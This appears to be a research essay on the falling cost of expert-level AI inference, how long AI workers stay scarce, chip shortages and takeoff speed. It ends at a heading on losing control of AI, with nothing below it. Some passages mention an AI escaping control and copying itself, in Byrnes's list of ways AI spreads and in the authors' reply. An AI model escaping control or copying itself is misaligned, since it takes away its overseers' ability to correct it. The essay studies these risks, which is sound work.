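The score is put on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient c is the yearly change in cost for a fixed score. The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since a sensible buyer would ignore the rest.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval |
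|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

A figure below 1 would mean that prices rose, so the software result, which is based on 13 data points, is compatible with no progress. This uncertainty is unfortunate because fixing real software is the closest of the three to expert work.

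These rates are much lower than the 9-fold to 900-fold yearly falls in Epoch AI's earlier work, which tracked the price per token. Newer models use many more tokens per question, which the price per token doesn't reflect.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model on each benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. On the science questions, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending. The link was much weaker in mathematics and software, where record scores improved only 12% to 14% faster than scores adjusted for cost. Ord's worry therefore seems to apply to some kinds of work much more than others.

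More recent data show an even faster decline. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That price fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when a score was first reached, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern in their science questions, where the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The price of an ability seems to fall fastest just after AI acquires it, which is when AI workers with that ability would be scarcest.

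One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors partly subsidize the prices. Models with public weights offer a way to test this, because any company with chips can sell access to them and competition keeps the price close to the cost of computing. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices for these models fell 4.6-fold a year on the science questions, almost the same as for all models. In mathematics, prices fell 4.7-fold a year for these models and 11.7-fold for all models, so thinner profit margins or subsidies may explain much of the overall decline there.

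The models now on sale fit the general pattern. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, its tokens cost 2.5 times as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra equalled Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task. In November the same firm reported, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task, which means the cost of reaching that score fell more than sixfold in about two months. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Sol did better than GPT-6 Astra on everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost.

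### A worked example

Suppose a task takes a specialist eight hours at $120 an hour, or $960. An AI succeeds in half its attempts, and the specialist spends an hour checking each attempt. The two ends of Ord's range give a cheap and an expensive version of this example.

| | Cheap inference ($0.40 per human hour) | Expensive inference ($350 per human hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Inference per attempt | $3.20 | $2,800 |
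| Checking per attempt | $120 | $120 |
| Cost per success (two attempts on average) | $246 | $5,840 |
| Cost per human hour | $31 | $730 |

The cheap version costs about a quarter of the human wage, and the expensive one six times as much. Almost all of the cheap version's cost is for checking. If inference cost 3% of the wage, which is nine times as much as in the cheap version, the total would rise only from $31 to $37 an hour. If inference were free, the total would still be $30. A second reader of Roodman and Bye's article made this point, predicting that the price of completed and checked work would fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

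The example favors the AI by assuming that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That may not hold, because GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third. If the AI in the example has the same record and succeeds half the time at the remaining third, a task it has failed once is probably one it can't do, and a second attempt has only a one in six chance of working. The employer might as well give the task to the specialist after one failure. The average cost is then $603 with cheap inference, or $75 per human hour, which is still a saving but a much smaller one.

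With this policy, trying the AI first saves an average of $480 of specialist time and costs $120 in checking, so it is worth doing if inference costs less than $360, or $45 per human hour. At 3% of the wage, inference costs $3.60 per human hour, so it could become twelve times as expensive and the AI would still be worth trying. The cost at o3's sweet spot, $40 per human hour, is also just under the $45 limit.

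Longer tasks are harder to justify. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of a task, so that its chance of success halves with every additional "half-life". The expected number of attempts is then:

attempts per success = 2^(task length ÷ half-life)

An agent with a half-life of eight hours needs, on average, two attempts at an eight-hour task but 32 at a forty-hour one. If checking each attempt takes an eighth as long as doing the task, those 32 checks cost $19,200, while a specialist would do the whole job for $4,800. Stakenborg concludes that longer half-lives greatly change which tasks are worth automating, while cheaper inference makes little difference. The model is deliberately simple, and a sensible manager would check the work partway through and keep the good parts. But it shows why reliability matters more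 than token prices once inference is this cheap.

The evidence suggests that expert-level AI will be cheap for typical professional work. Inference costs a small fraction of a human's wage, and the price of AI labour depends mainly on how often the AI fails and how long people take to notice. None of the models in Hong's office test met the standard for an employee, so people still need to check their work. A serious shortage of chips could still raise inference prices.

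### Where expensive inference is worth buying

Some buyers have good reason to pay much more. When a computer can check the answers, an AI can keep trying without taking up anyone's time. METR cites AlphaCode, an early programming system, which solved almost no problems on its first attempt, over 15% with a thousand attempts and over 30% with a million. Going from a thousand attempts to a million took a thousand times as much computing, so only a valuable problem would justify it. Without automatic checking, the common ways of choosing the best answer stop giving better results after a few hundred attempts.

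Comparing AI costs with wages doesn't work when no specialist can do the task. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, about a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades, so an hourly wage is a poor measure of what the answer was worth. METR notes that OpenAI has published the model's chance of solving the problem at different levels of inference spending.

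More often, expensive inference buys a somewhat better result than the next cheapest model gives. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 60 and cost $2.75 per task in July, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 and cost $1.04. Few customers need that extra point. The price difference can be larger in scientific work. Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on a test of scientific computing, 68.1%, at $23.80 per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol cost $5.47. That difference of about $18 per task would matter little to a laboratory whose scientists earn $100 an hour.

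That lead was also brief. By November, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this test at less than a third of the cost.

AI can also be expensive to run on tasks that people can do. Gundlach and colleagues mention that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task in 2024 to run o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A person can solve most of the puzzles in a few minutes.

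## Estimating how long the scarcity lasts

The scarcity ends when AI experts cost less than human ones and enough copies are running for ordinary buyers to hire them. Cheaper inference and new chips shorten it, and the model's developer can also buy or rent chips that other companies have been using. If recent trends continue, the scarcity would last roughly one to three years, depending mostly on how expensive the first AI experts are.

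### When AI becomes cheaper than a person

If an hour of AI expert work first costs R times the human wage, and the price falls F-fold every year, the time until the two are equal is:

years to parity = log R ÷ log F

An AI worker that starts at 10 times the human wage will cost the same as a human in about 11 months if prices fall 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye measured. If prices fall 5-fold a year, close to the MIT estimate for science questions, it will take about 17 months. An AI that starts at 100 times the wage will take twice as long in each case.

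| First price of an AI expert hour | Months to parity, 5-fold yearly fall | Months to parity, 13-fold yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times the wage | 8 | 5 |
| 10 times the wage | 17 | 11 |
| 100 times the wage | 34 | 22 |
| 1,000 times the wage | 52 | 32 |

Because the formula uses the logarithm of the starting price, an error in that price has a fairly small effect on the result. Someone who underestimates it tenfold will be wrong about the date of parity by 11 to 17 months. A wrong guess about how fast prices fall each year can cause a larger error. If prices only halved each year, an AI that started at 10 times the wage would take 40 months to reach parity.

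The price probably falls fastest at the start. If the decline slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over two years, in line with Roodman and Bye's data, a price that starts at 10 times the wage falls to the wage in about 7 months, and one that starts at 100 times the wage does so in about 16 months.

Human checking makes the scarcity last longer, because it doesn't get cheaper as inference does. In the expensive version of the earlier worked example, the AI cost about six times the wage, which would suggest parity in 8 to 13 months if the whole cost fell as fast as the price of inference. Because the cost of checking stays the same, inference has to fall from $2,800 to $360 per attempt to reach parity, which takes 10 to 15 months.

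### Why chip growth and price falls overlap

Steve Newman, a software engineer, reports in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) that the world's installed AI computing power doubles every seven months (a 3.3-fold increase each year). If each AI worker continued to need the same amount of compute, hardware growth alone would allow ten times as many workers after about 23 months.

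Installed compute grows 3.3-fold a year, and better algorithms let the same compute run more workers. Gundlach and colleagues put the fall in prices for a fixed level of ability at 5- to 10-fold a year. When they removed the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, an improvement of about 3-fold a year remained, which they attribute to better algorithms. Multiplying this by the growth in compute gives about 10 times as many workers each year, so a tenfold increase takes about 12 months. Using the full fall in prices would give 16 to 33 times as many workers each year, and a tenfold increase in eight to ten months. But that would count newer chips twice, because they do more calculation per dollar, which lowers prices, and also account for part of the growth in installed compute. It would also include price cuts caused by competition between AI companies, which free no chips.

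Growth in chip production may also slow. Newman points out that before ChatGPT appeared, factories already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to making AI chips. That spare capacity is running out. He mentions a forecast that AI will take 69% of the world's production of DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, in 2027. Giving AI all the remaining DRAM would raise its supply by only 45%, and any further growth would need new factories. If installed compute doubled only every two years, the tenfold increase in workers would take 19 months instead of 12, even if algorithms kept improving as fast as before. A scarcity period that begins in 2030 could therefore last longer than one that begins in 2027.

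### Whether a developer could rent everyone else's chips

Stewart Hunter and Taylor counted only the developer's own chips because they doubted the developer could quickly get many more. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected to this when they published their estimate.

Byrnes imagined a company whose AI could replace a skilled person in any remote job. Such a company could turn rented chips directly into revenue, so it could pay cloud providers more than any other customer could. It would spend the revenue on more chips until its AI was running on most of the chips in the world. A second company with equally good AI would make little difference, because the chips would run expert-level AI whichever company outbid the other.

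He listed three other ways the AI could spread: someone might steal or leak the weights, other developers might build an equivalent model, or the AI might escape control and copy itself. He therefore expected it to stay on its developer's chips for perhaps a few months. He added that those months would matter only if something happened in them that changed what came afterwards, and he doubted that anything would.

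Another participant replied that the developer's revenue can grow only as fast as its customers decide to spend, and that cloud providers have contracts with other companies. The participant added that a company rich enough to outbid the rest of the world would already have transformed the economy. One of the original authors agreed about the contracts. He expected the developer to get more chips over time, but thought it unclear how quickly. He also thought few companies would be close enough behind to build an equivalent model, so these competitors might double or triple the total number of AI workers but not add many more.

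Contracts are probably a weaker obstacle than slow adoption by customers. In the spring of 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three (Tunguz 2026, *ai compute crisis 2026*). If such contracts expire evenly, a third of the chips they cover come free each year. Tenants can also sublet, and a developer with expert-level AI could offer them a good price. Adoption is harder to speed up because, even if the AI were very good, most firms would take time to work out which jobs to give it and how to check the results.

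Anthropic's dealings with SpaceX are partial evidence that a developer with a popular model can rent even a rival's chips, and on a scale that nearly matches its existing budget. Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, reports that Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion through 2029 for computing power from SpaceX, whose chatbot Grok competes with Claude. The payments should reach $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion.

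However, Newman writes that Musk's company could not use the first data centre it handed to Anthropic, so Anthropic didn't have to outbid anyone who badly needed the chips. Sen reports that Anthropic may let its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's older H200 chips lapse. A company that could profit from every chip it rented would be unlikely to give any up. This fits the point about slow customers, but it doesn't refute Byrnes, because no current model can replace a skilled person in any remote job.

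### The AI coldsnap

Stewart Hunter and Taylor give another reason to expect AI workers to stay scarce for a long time. They describe an "AI coldsnap", in which AI reaches roughly human level and then stays there, perhaps for years. They suggest five possible causes, none of which would stop every source of additional workers.

| Cause | What keeps AI near human level | What could still add workers |
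|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Current methods stop producing better models | More chips, cheaper inference |
| Pause | Governments halt frontier development | More chips, and cheaper inference if the rules allow work on it |
| Collapse | A war over Taiwan, for example, disrupts chip production | Cheaper inference |
| Abstention | Developers hold back because they consider the next step too dangerous | More chips, if developers choose to run more copies |
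| Windup | The next model takes months to train and may cost hundreds of billions of dollars | More chips, cheaper inference |

Byrnes replied that these causes might delay a better model but have little to do with how many copies of the existing one would run. A shortage of new chips, for instance, doesn't stop anyone from running the model on existing chips. He also expected a war to make rival countries more eager to steal the model. The authors answered that a pause might apply to every company near the frontier, and that an AI barely at human level is less likely to escape than a much more capable one.

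Byrnes seems mostly right about the duration. Of the five causes, a collapse in chip production would lengthen the scarcity most clearly. With no new chips and a 3-fold yearly improvement in algorithms, the number of workers would take 25 months instead of 12 to grow tenfold. A coldsnap would still make scarcity more important while it lasted, because without a better model, the number of human-level workers would largely determine how much AI could change society.

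### The chip shortage of 2026

AI companies ran short of chips in 2026 even though none of them sold a general-purpose expert. Newman attributes the shortage to agents. One request to an agent can keep a model working for hours, and a programmer who runs several agents at once can use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user might in a year. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's token traffic rose from 6 billion to 15 billion a minute between October 2025 and March 2026. Traffic therefore grew 2.5-fold in about five months, while a stock of chips that doubles every seven months would grow only 1.6-fold.

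The companies responded by rationing compute. Anthropic tightened its usage limits. Its service for developers was available only 98.95% of the time, which means it was down for nearly eight hours a month. OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, to free chips for programming and business products. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company faced "very tough trades" over projects it lacked the compute to pursue.

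Rents for older chips rose in 2026, although they normally fall as better chips come out. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in April that rents for Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, had risen 40%. Tunguz puts the rent for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at $4.08 an hour that month, up from $2.75 two months earlier.

Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices fell during the year while chip rents rose. He credits cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. He also thinks that AI companies' costs exceed what they can charge, and if so, some of the fall may not last. A chip shortage prolongs scarcity only modestly. If rents doubled and developers passed the whole increase on to customers, parity with human wages would come three to five months later.

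### Whether the shortage has eased

By late November 2026, some sellers had more chips than they could rent out. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply", and *AI算力市場變天*, from the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews, gives details from that report. An executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30% to 40% in a few weeks. At an event for trading chip contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. SpaceX cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to $10–$12.

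The shortage is easing unevenly. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips are getting cheaper while large, well-networked groups are getting more expensive. He was looking for chips to rent so that SpaceX could keep more of its own for training. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* cites the news site TechCrunch's view that the chips may just be badly distributed, since some AI companies rented more than they needed. That view is based mostly on data from smaller cloud companies, and data from the largest providers might look different. The shortage is still severe in China, where a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that costs about $600,000 elsewhere fetched $2.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

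Prices are also still high compared with the spring. Sen reports that the H200 recently rented for $6.53 an hour, well above the April rent for the newer Blackwell chips. The shortage has therefore eased from its peak but hasn't ended.

Nobody knows whether the easing will last. Bank of America's analysts said in the spring that demand would exceed supply until at least 2029, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still considers the world's computing infrastructure badly underbuilt. But Newcomer's *Compute Crunch* reports that two investors turned down deals with chip-trading startups because the shortage might be temporary. Conditions in the chip market when the first expert-level model arrives will affect how quickly it spreads. Its developer could rent idle chips within weeks during a glut, but during a shortage it would have to persuade other companies to give up theirs.

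### Why the best AI labour may stay scarce

Anton Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that how long one level of ability stays scarce is the wrong thing to measure for anyone who needs the best AI available. As one model becomes plentiful, a better and scarcer one takes its place. Falling costs will soon make the abilities of Claude Mythos cheap, he writes, but they won't make its successor cheaper than Mythos was. Each user of a frontier model also takes up chips that another user could have had.

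Suppose a new generation of AI comes out every six months and always costs 10 times the human wage at release, and the price of each generation then falls 13-fold a year. A model costs 2.8 times the wage after six months, when the next generation comes out, and about three quarters of the wage after a year. The newest generation therefore always costs more than a person, even though each generation becomes cheaper than a person within a year.

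Newman describes the same thing as a customer. He pays Anthropic and OpenAI $200 a month each. He expects the same abilities to cost $20 a month in a year's time, but expects to be spending more by then because he will want the newest ones.

The rising cost of running the best models generally supports Leicht, despite exceptions such as GPT-6.2 Astra. But these models are mostly expensive compared with older models. If inference costs only about 3% of what a person would charge, the starting price of 10 times the wage is far too high for most work.

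Many customers also don't need the newest model. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that a fairly cheap model can do a lot of work, and that the companies using AI most are slowing their spending fastest. This suggests that not all of them are in a race that only the best AI could win. Leicht's argument is strongest where people compete directly and a small advantage decides the result.

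### Which risks depend on the frontier

Some dangers appear once AI reaches a certain level of capability, even if better models exist. A model that can guide an amateur through making a known poison, for example, remains just as dangerous after a more capable model comes out. Scarcity delays these risks, but the delay may be short. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. The true gap may be longer, because Newman finds that open models from China do better on benchmarks than in real use. The consumer-chip figure also comes from models below expert level, and long reasoning would run slowly on a single chip.

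Other dangers depend on who has the best AI at a given moment. A company or government that wants to dominate its rivals gains little from a model its rivals can also afford. The most capable AI, which may be the hardest to control, runs first on its developer's machines, and the people supervising it may need help from AI of similar ability. Scarcity could affect these risks for as long as developers keep building more capable models, even if each model became cheap within a year.

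In computer security, the model an attacker needs depends on the defender. An attacker can use last year's model to break into a system that nobody has updated, but needs something better if the defender has already used this year's model to find and fix the same flaws. Cheap old models are therefore most dangerous to organisations that are slow to install updates, while scarce new ones matter most when both sides are well equipped.

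## Judging the effect on the speed of AI progress

If AI workers can do AI research, their number affects how soon better AI arrives. People have argued since at least 2010 about the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Much of that argument depends on how much spare hardware exists when the first capable system is ready.

### The overhang argument

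*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) begins with a forecast by several AI researchers that computers more powerful than the human brain would become cheap within a few decades, and that the software for human-level AI would follow within another two decades, before 2060. Critics usually dispute the second step, because having fast hardware doesn't mean anyone knows how to write the software.

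Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about the same work, explains why it matters whether the critics are right. If hardware is the obstacle, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a computer big enough to run it. The AI will take up most of that computer, so the number of copies can grow only as fast as the hardware. If software is the obstacle, computers will keep improving for years while researchers look for the missing ideas. Once they find those ideas, the available hardware can run many copies at once, all of which can start improving AI.

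AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses its title as the name for the second situation, also known as compute overhang. In the opposite case, the first powerful AI is very expensive and therefore stays rare. Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early, gradual takeoff, and pessimists a late, sudden one. He worried more about the late one because most societies would be unprepared.

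The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, gives his basic equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance, because a project can improve its AI's performance just by buying more computers. Copies of the AI that do research add to optimization power. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting years or less was more likely than one lasting decades. But he allowed that the first human-level machine might need supercomputers that would be expensive to duplicate.

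A member of the reading group doubted that much spare hardware would be left, because if hardware is cheap and useful, a project will already be using a lot of it before its AI reaches human level. This argument has held up well, since the companies that build large language models buy nearly all the chips they can.

Those companies have an overhang anyway, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) gives the example of Meta, which trained a version of its Llama 3 model on about 24,000 chips. Each chip can generate about 2,000 tokens per second, enough for 50 copies at 40 tokens per second each. The training cluster could therefore run about 1.2 million copies on the day training finished. Sandberg's rule that a project at the limit of its budget has no room for more copies doesn't hold for models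 like this.

Commenters on that post disagreed about what a million copies could achieve. One pointed out that 100,000 instances of GPT-4 working together are far less capable than a much better model would be. Another thought that identical copies might share blind spots. However, anything one copy learns can go into an update for all of them, which no human organisation can do.

### Whether expensive inference slows the takeoff

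In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its scores on a mathematics test rose steadily as OpenAI used more computing power on each question. A forum post that month argued that the first human-level AI would therefore cost billions of dollars to train and millions to run. Developers would reach human level sooner, because more thinking could make up for a smaller model. But it would take longer for everyone to have such an AI on their phone, and people could use that time to test and improve the AI. The post concluded that faster progress was safer in this case.

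The author also expected fewer surprises, because a developer could give the current model 100 times the inference compute to preview what a model with 100 times the training compute could do. One reader replied that no amount of inference would let GPT-2, a model from 2019, solve competition mathematics. The author answered that GPT-2 had no training in long reasoning. Both points suggest that such a preview can miss abilities that depend on better training.

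The most damaging reply was that a company that builds an extremely capable AI will want to use the first copies for its own AI research. High running costs may keep the AI away from ordinary customers, but its developer has the chips to run it and the strongest reason to do so.

Another reader suggested that costly AI might discover a much cheaper kind of AI. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so intelligence doesn't have to use as much power as today's data centres do. A method that cut running costs a hundredfold would save money on every later copy, so a developer could reasonably spend heavily looking for one.

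A third reply was that moderately expensive AI researchers could still speed up work that has to happen in sequence, even if there were few of them, because each could work faster than a person. A large model generates about 100 tokens per second around the clock. If a person thinks at one token per second for eight hours a day, the model generates 300 times as many tokens per day. An AI that needs 100 times as many tokens as a person for the same work would still finish in about a third of the time, but one that needs 1,000 times as many would be slower than the person.

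The post was probably right that expensive inference delays the spread of AI through society, but its case for a delay in AI research was much weaker. One sceptical reader expected AI to improve itself far beyond human level in months rather than years, even with a shortage of computing power.

### Few workers for an economy, many for a laboratory

Epoch AI counts about 10,000 staff at the leading AI companies, not all of them researchers. Its median estimate is that OpenAI's chips could run 7 million AI workers in 2025. That is 700 times the companies' combined staff, but still a tiny fraction of the world's workforce of more than three billion.

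The comparison still holds if AI workers are much scarcer. If each task needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips support 24,000 to 240,000 workers. Even the higher figure is less than one AI worker for every 10,000 people with jobs, so the direct effect on the world economy would be small. But if OpenAI assigned a tenth of these workers to AI research, it would have 2,400 to 24,000 more researchers, equivalent to between a quarter and more than double the whole industry's staff.

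Scarcity can therefore hold back the wider effects of AI for a year or two while AI research speeds up. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson similarly distinguished how fast AI's abilities improve from how fast its effects grow. He guessed that it would take about three years to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. He thought that businesses and governments would take about ten years to put AI to work on nearly all of those tasks, provided it did what people wanted. He also noted that a company might use its best AI on research before selling it widely. If copies are scarce, the company has to choose between research and sales.

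There could be too few AI workers even for research. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) mentions this possibility for the case where human-level AI is easy to train, needing less than 10²⁸ FLOP. A smaller training run means a smaller cluster, which can run fewer copies. For example, a cluster that did 10²⁸ FLOP in 115 days could run about 100,000 copies if each needed 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, Davidson's best guess for a human-level AI.

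Davidson considered this unlikely. His best guess was that training a human-level AI would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that by the time anyone had trained one, the world could run about ten trillion copies. But the same model gave a median date of 2043 for AI that could do all cognitive work. Since 2023, AI has come much closer to that than the date suggests, so the case with few copies deserves more weight than he gave it. Even then, he expected AI far beyond human level within a year of human-level AI.

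### Whether labour or experiments limit AI research

A larger staff speeds up research only if it has enough resources. AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If they already have more good ideas than they have the chips to test, hiring more researchers won't help much.

Some of the work also has to happen in order. Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people could do in one year what 1,000 people could do in ten, because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. He observed that since 1970 hardware had become a billion times more powerful and the number of people working in computer science had grown 20-fold, without a matching improvement in AI.

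Economists describe such limits with a constant-elasticity production function. For AI research it can take this form:

R = [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is the amount of research done in a year, C is the compute used for experiments, and L is the combined labour of people and AI. All three are measured as multiples of their starting levels. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute relative to labour. The number ρ determines how well compute and labour can replace each other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ).

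At an elasticity of zero, labour and compute are useful only in a fixed ratio, like drivers and taxis. Below 1, extra labour helps less and less, and the amount of compute limits how much research can be done. At 1 or above, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

Suppose ρ is −0.5, which gives an elasticity of two thirds, and labour and compute have equal weight. Ten times as much labour then makes research 2.3 times as fast. A thousand times as much makes it 3.8 times as fast, and no amount of labour makes it more than 4 times as fast. The first few AI researchers for each human would therefore bring a large part of the possible gain.

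Davidson used the same value of ρ for a different limit, the degree to which tasks that AI can't do hold back the ones it can. The value was his best guess, based on only weakly relevant evidence. If AI takes over half of the tasks in research, people can spend twice as much time on the rest. Research output then doubles, as long as there are enough AI workers to keep up with the people. With unlimited AI workers and ρ at −0.5, it rises eightfold. If AI takes over three quarters of the tasks, the increase ranges from 4-fold to 64-fold. A shortage of AI workers would keep a company near the bottom of these ranges, which is still a large improvement.

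The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity in 2025, using data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their basic model it was about 2.6, which would make labour a good replacement for compute. The estimate fell to about zero when they accounted for the growing size of the best models, which means the same chips can run fewer full-scale experiments.

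The effect on the speed of AI progress depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. They often can, but some improvements that work in a small model fail in a large one. We can also learn little about what would happen if only labour grew from data on four companies that were hiring people and buying chips at the same time.

### AI researchers and experiments need the same chips

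Unlike human researchers, AI researchers also use up compute that experiments need. This is worse when AI workers are scarce, because each one takes more chips.

Suppose a company has 2,500 human researchers and the equivalent of 500,000 H100s for research, which it can divide between running experiments and running AI researchers. Each AI researcher takes a tenth of a chip, or ten chips if it needs a hundred times as much inference. Both figures are close to the earlier estimates for GPT-5. The table shows how much faster research gets with the best division of the chips, if labour and compute have equal weight.

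| Elasticity | Expensive AI researchers (10 chips each) | Cheap AI researchers (0.1 chips each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain |
| 0.67 | 1.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 | 2.3 times | 22 times |
| 2.6 | 6.8 times | about 650 times |

At an elasticity of two thirds, the company gives 23% of its chips to about 12,000 AI researchers if AI is expensive, and 7% to about 365,000 if it is cheap. Making each AI researcher a hundred times as expensive only halves the speed of research. The same change would cut the number of AI workers that a given set of chips could supply to the rest of the economy by a factor of 100.

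Scarcity matters far more if labour can easily replace compute. At an elasticity of 2.6, the company with expensive AI makes research 6.8 times as fast, about a hundredth of the speedup that cheap AI would allow. But to reach that speed, it would have to give nearly all its chips to AI researchers and run hardly any experiments. Few people who train models would expect that to work, so the bottom row is probably unreliable for such large changes.

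Scarcity therefore slows AI research compared with a world where copies of AI workers are cheap, though probably much less than it slows everything else. Research still goes faster than it would without AI workers.

A company could avoid part of the trade-off by diverting chips from serving customers, but it would lose revenue that it needs to buy more chips. It could also reserve the AI researchers for work where a few good decisions make many experiments unnecessary.

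### What AI companies' own research shows

Anthropic's staff already use unreleased models in the company's research, which fits the argument, made in the reply to the o1 post, that a developer will be one of the first users of its own AI. Some of the staff estimated a 12-fold gain in productivity, but this is weaker evidence about the pace of research, because people can misjudge their own output and still have to wait for experiments to finish.

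The tasks that AI does badly are a better guide to how much it will speed up AI progress. OpenAI's agents are much more reliable at monitoring training runs than at launching them, and METR found no model that could design a usable test of AI ability. Davidson's reasoning implies that such tasks will limit the total gain, however many agents a company runs.

When chips are scarce, a company gains most from AI that is good at choosing experiments. If such AI produced the same findings with half the compute, the company would in effect have doubled its chips for experiments. It wouldn't need a million copies of the AI, because deciding which experiment to run takes far less computation than training a large model. Even expensive AI researchers could pay for themselves if each prevented enough wasted training runs.

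### How expensive thinking becomes cheap

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do AI research build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Software improvements alone could drive this loop, without new chips. One way this might happen is through iterated distillation and amplification, which trains a cheaper model to reproduce the results of slow, expensive reasoning.

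The Go program AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, is the best-known example. It began with a neural network that looked at a board position and gave two answers: how likely a skilled player was to choose each possible move, and how likely the current player was to win. The network gave these answers at once, without looking ahead. As Ord explains, DeepMind then improved it in a cycle:

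1. Amplify. The program used the network thousands of times to explore possible moves and countermoves before it chose one. This search made it a much better player, at a much higher cost per move.
2. Play. Two copies of the amplified program played 25,000 games against each other.
3. Distil. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search favoured and the winners of the games. The network could now make many of the better choices without the search.
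4. Repeat. The improved network guided a new search, which played better than the last one and gave the network something better to learn from.

After 36 hours, the program with search was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, with a rating of 5,185. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s.

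The final network was rated 3,055 without any search, about as strong as a human professional. Playing at that level had once needed a long search, but now it only required running the network once per move. If the same thing worked for language models, a developer could use a few very expensive AI experts to train cheap ones, and the scarcity would end without new chips.

The network with search was more than 2,000 rating points stronger than the network alone, so the strongest play still required a lot of computation for search. Distillation may therefore make each level of ability cheap while the highest level stays scarce, as has happened with the prices of language models.

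A developer could try the same cycle with a language model by letting it reason for a long time and training a new model to give the final answers directly. Ord warns that the gains might stop after a few rounds, each new model might have to be much larger than the last, or each round might take too long. Go also has an exact rule for who has won. Mathematics and programming come close, because a computer can check a proof or run a program, but nobody has such a test for a business plan or a research programme. Without one, a developer might train the next model on wrong answers that look right, which would make it worse.

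Even partial success would shorten the scarcity. At recent rates, better algorithms and new chips together increase the number of AI workers tenfold in about 12 months. If expensive AI researchers make algorithmic progress 1.6 times as fast, as in the example with an elasticity of two thirds, the tenfold increase takes a little over nine months. If cheap AI researchers make it 3.2 times as fast, the increase takes about six months. These figures assume that improvements don't get harder to find, though they usually do.

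## Judging the effect on the risk of losing control of AI

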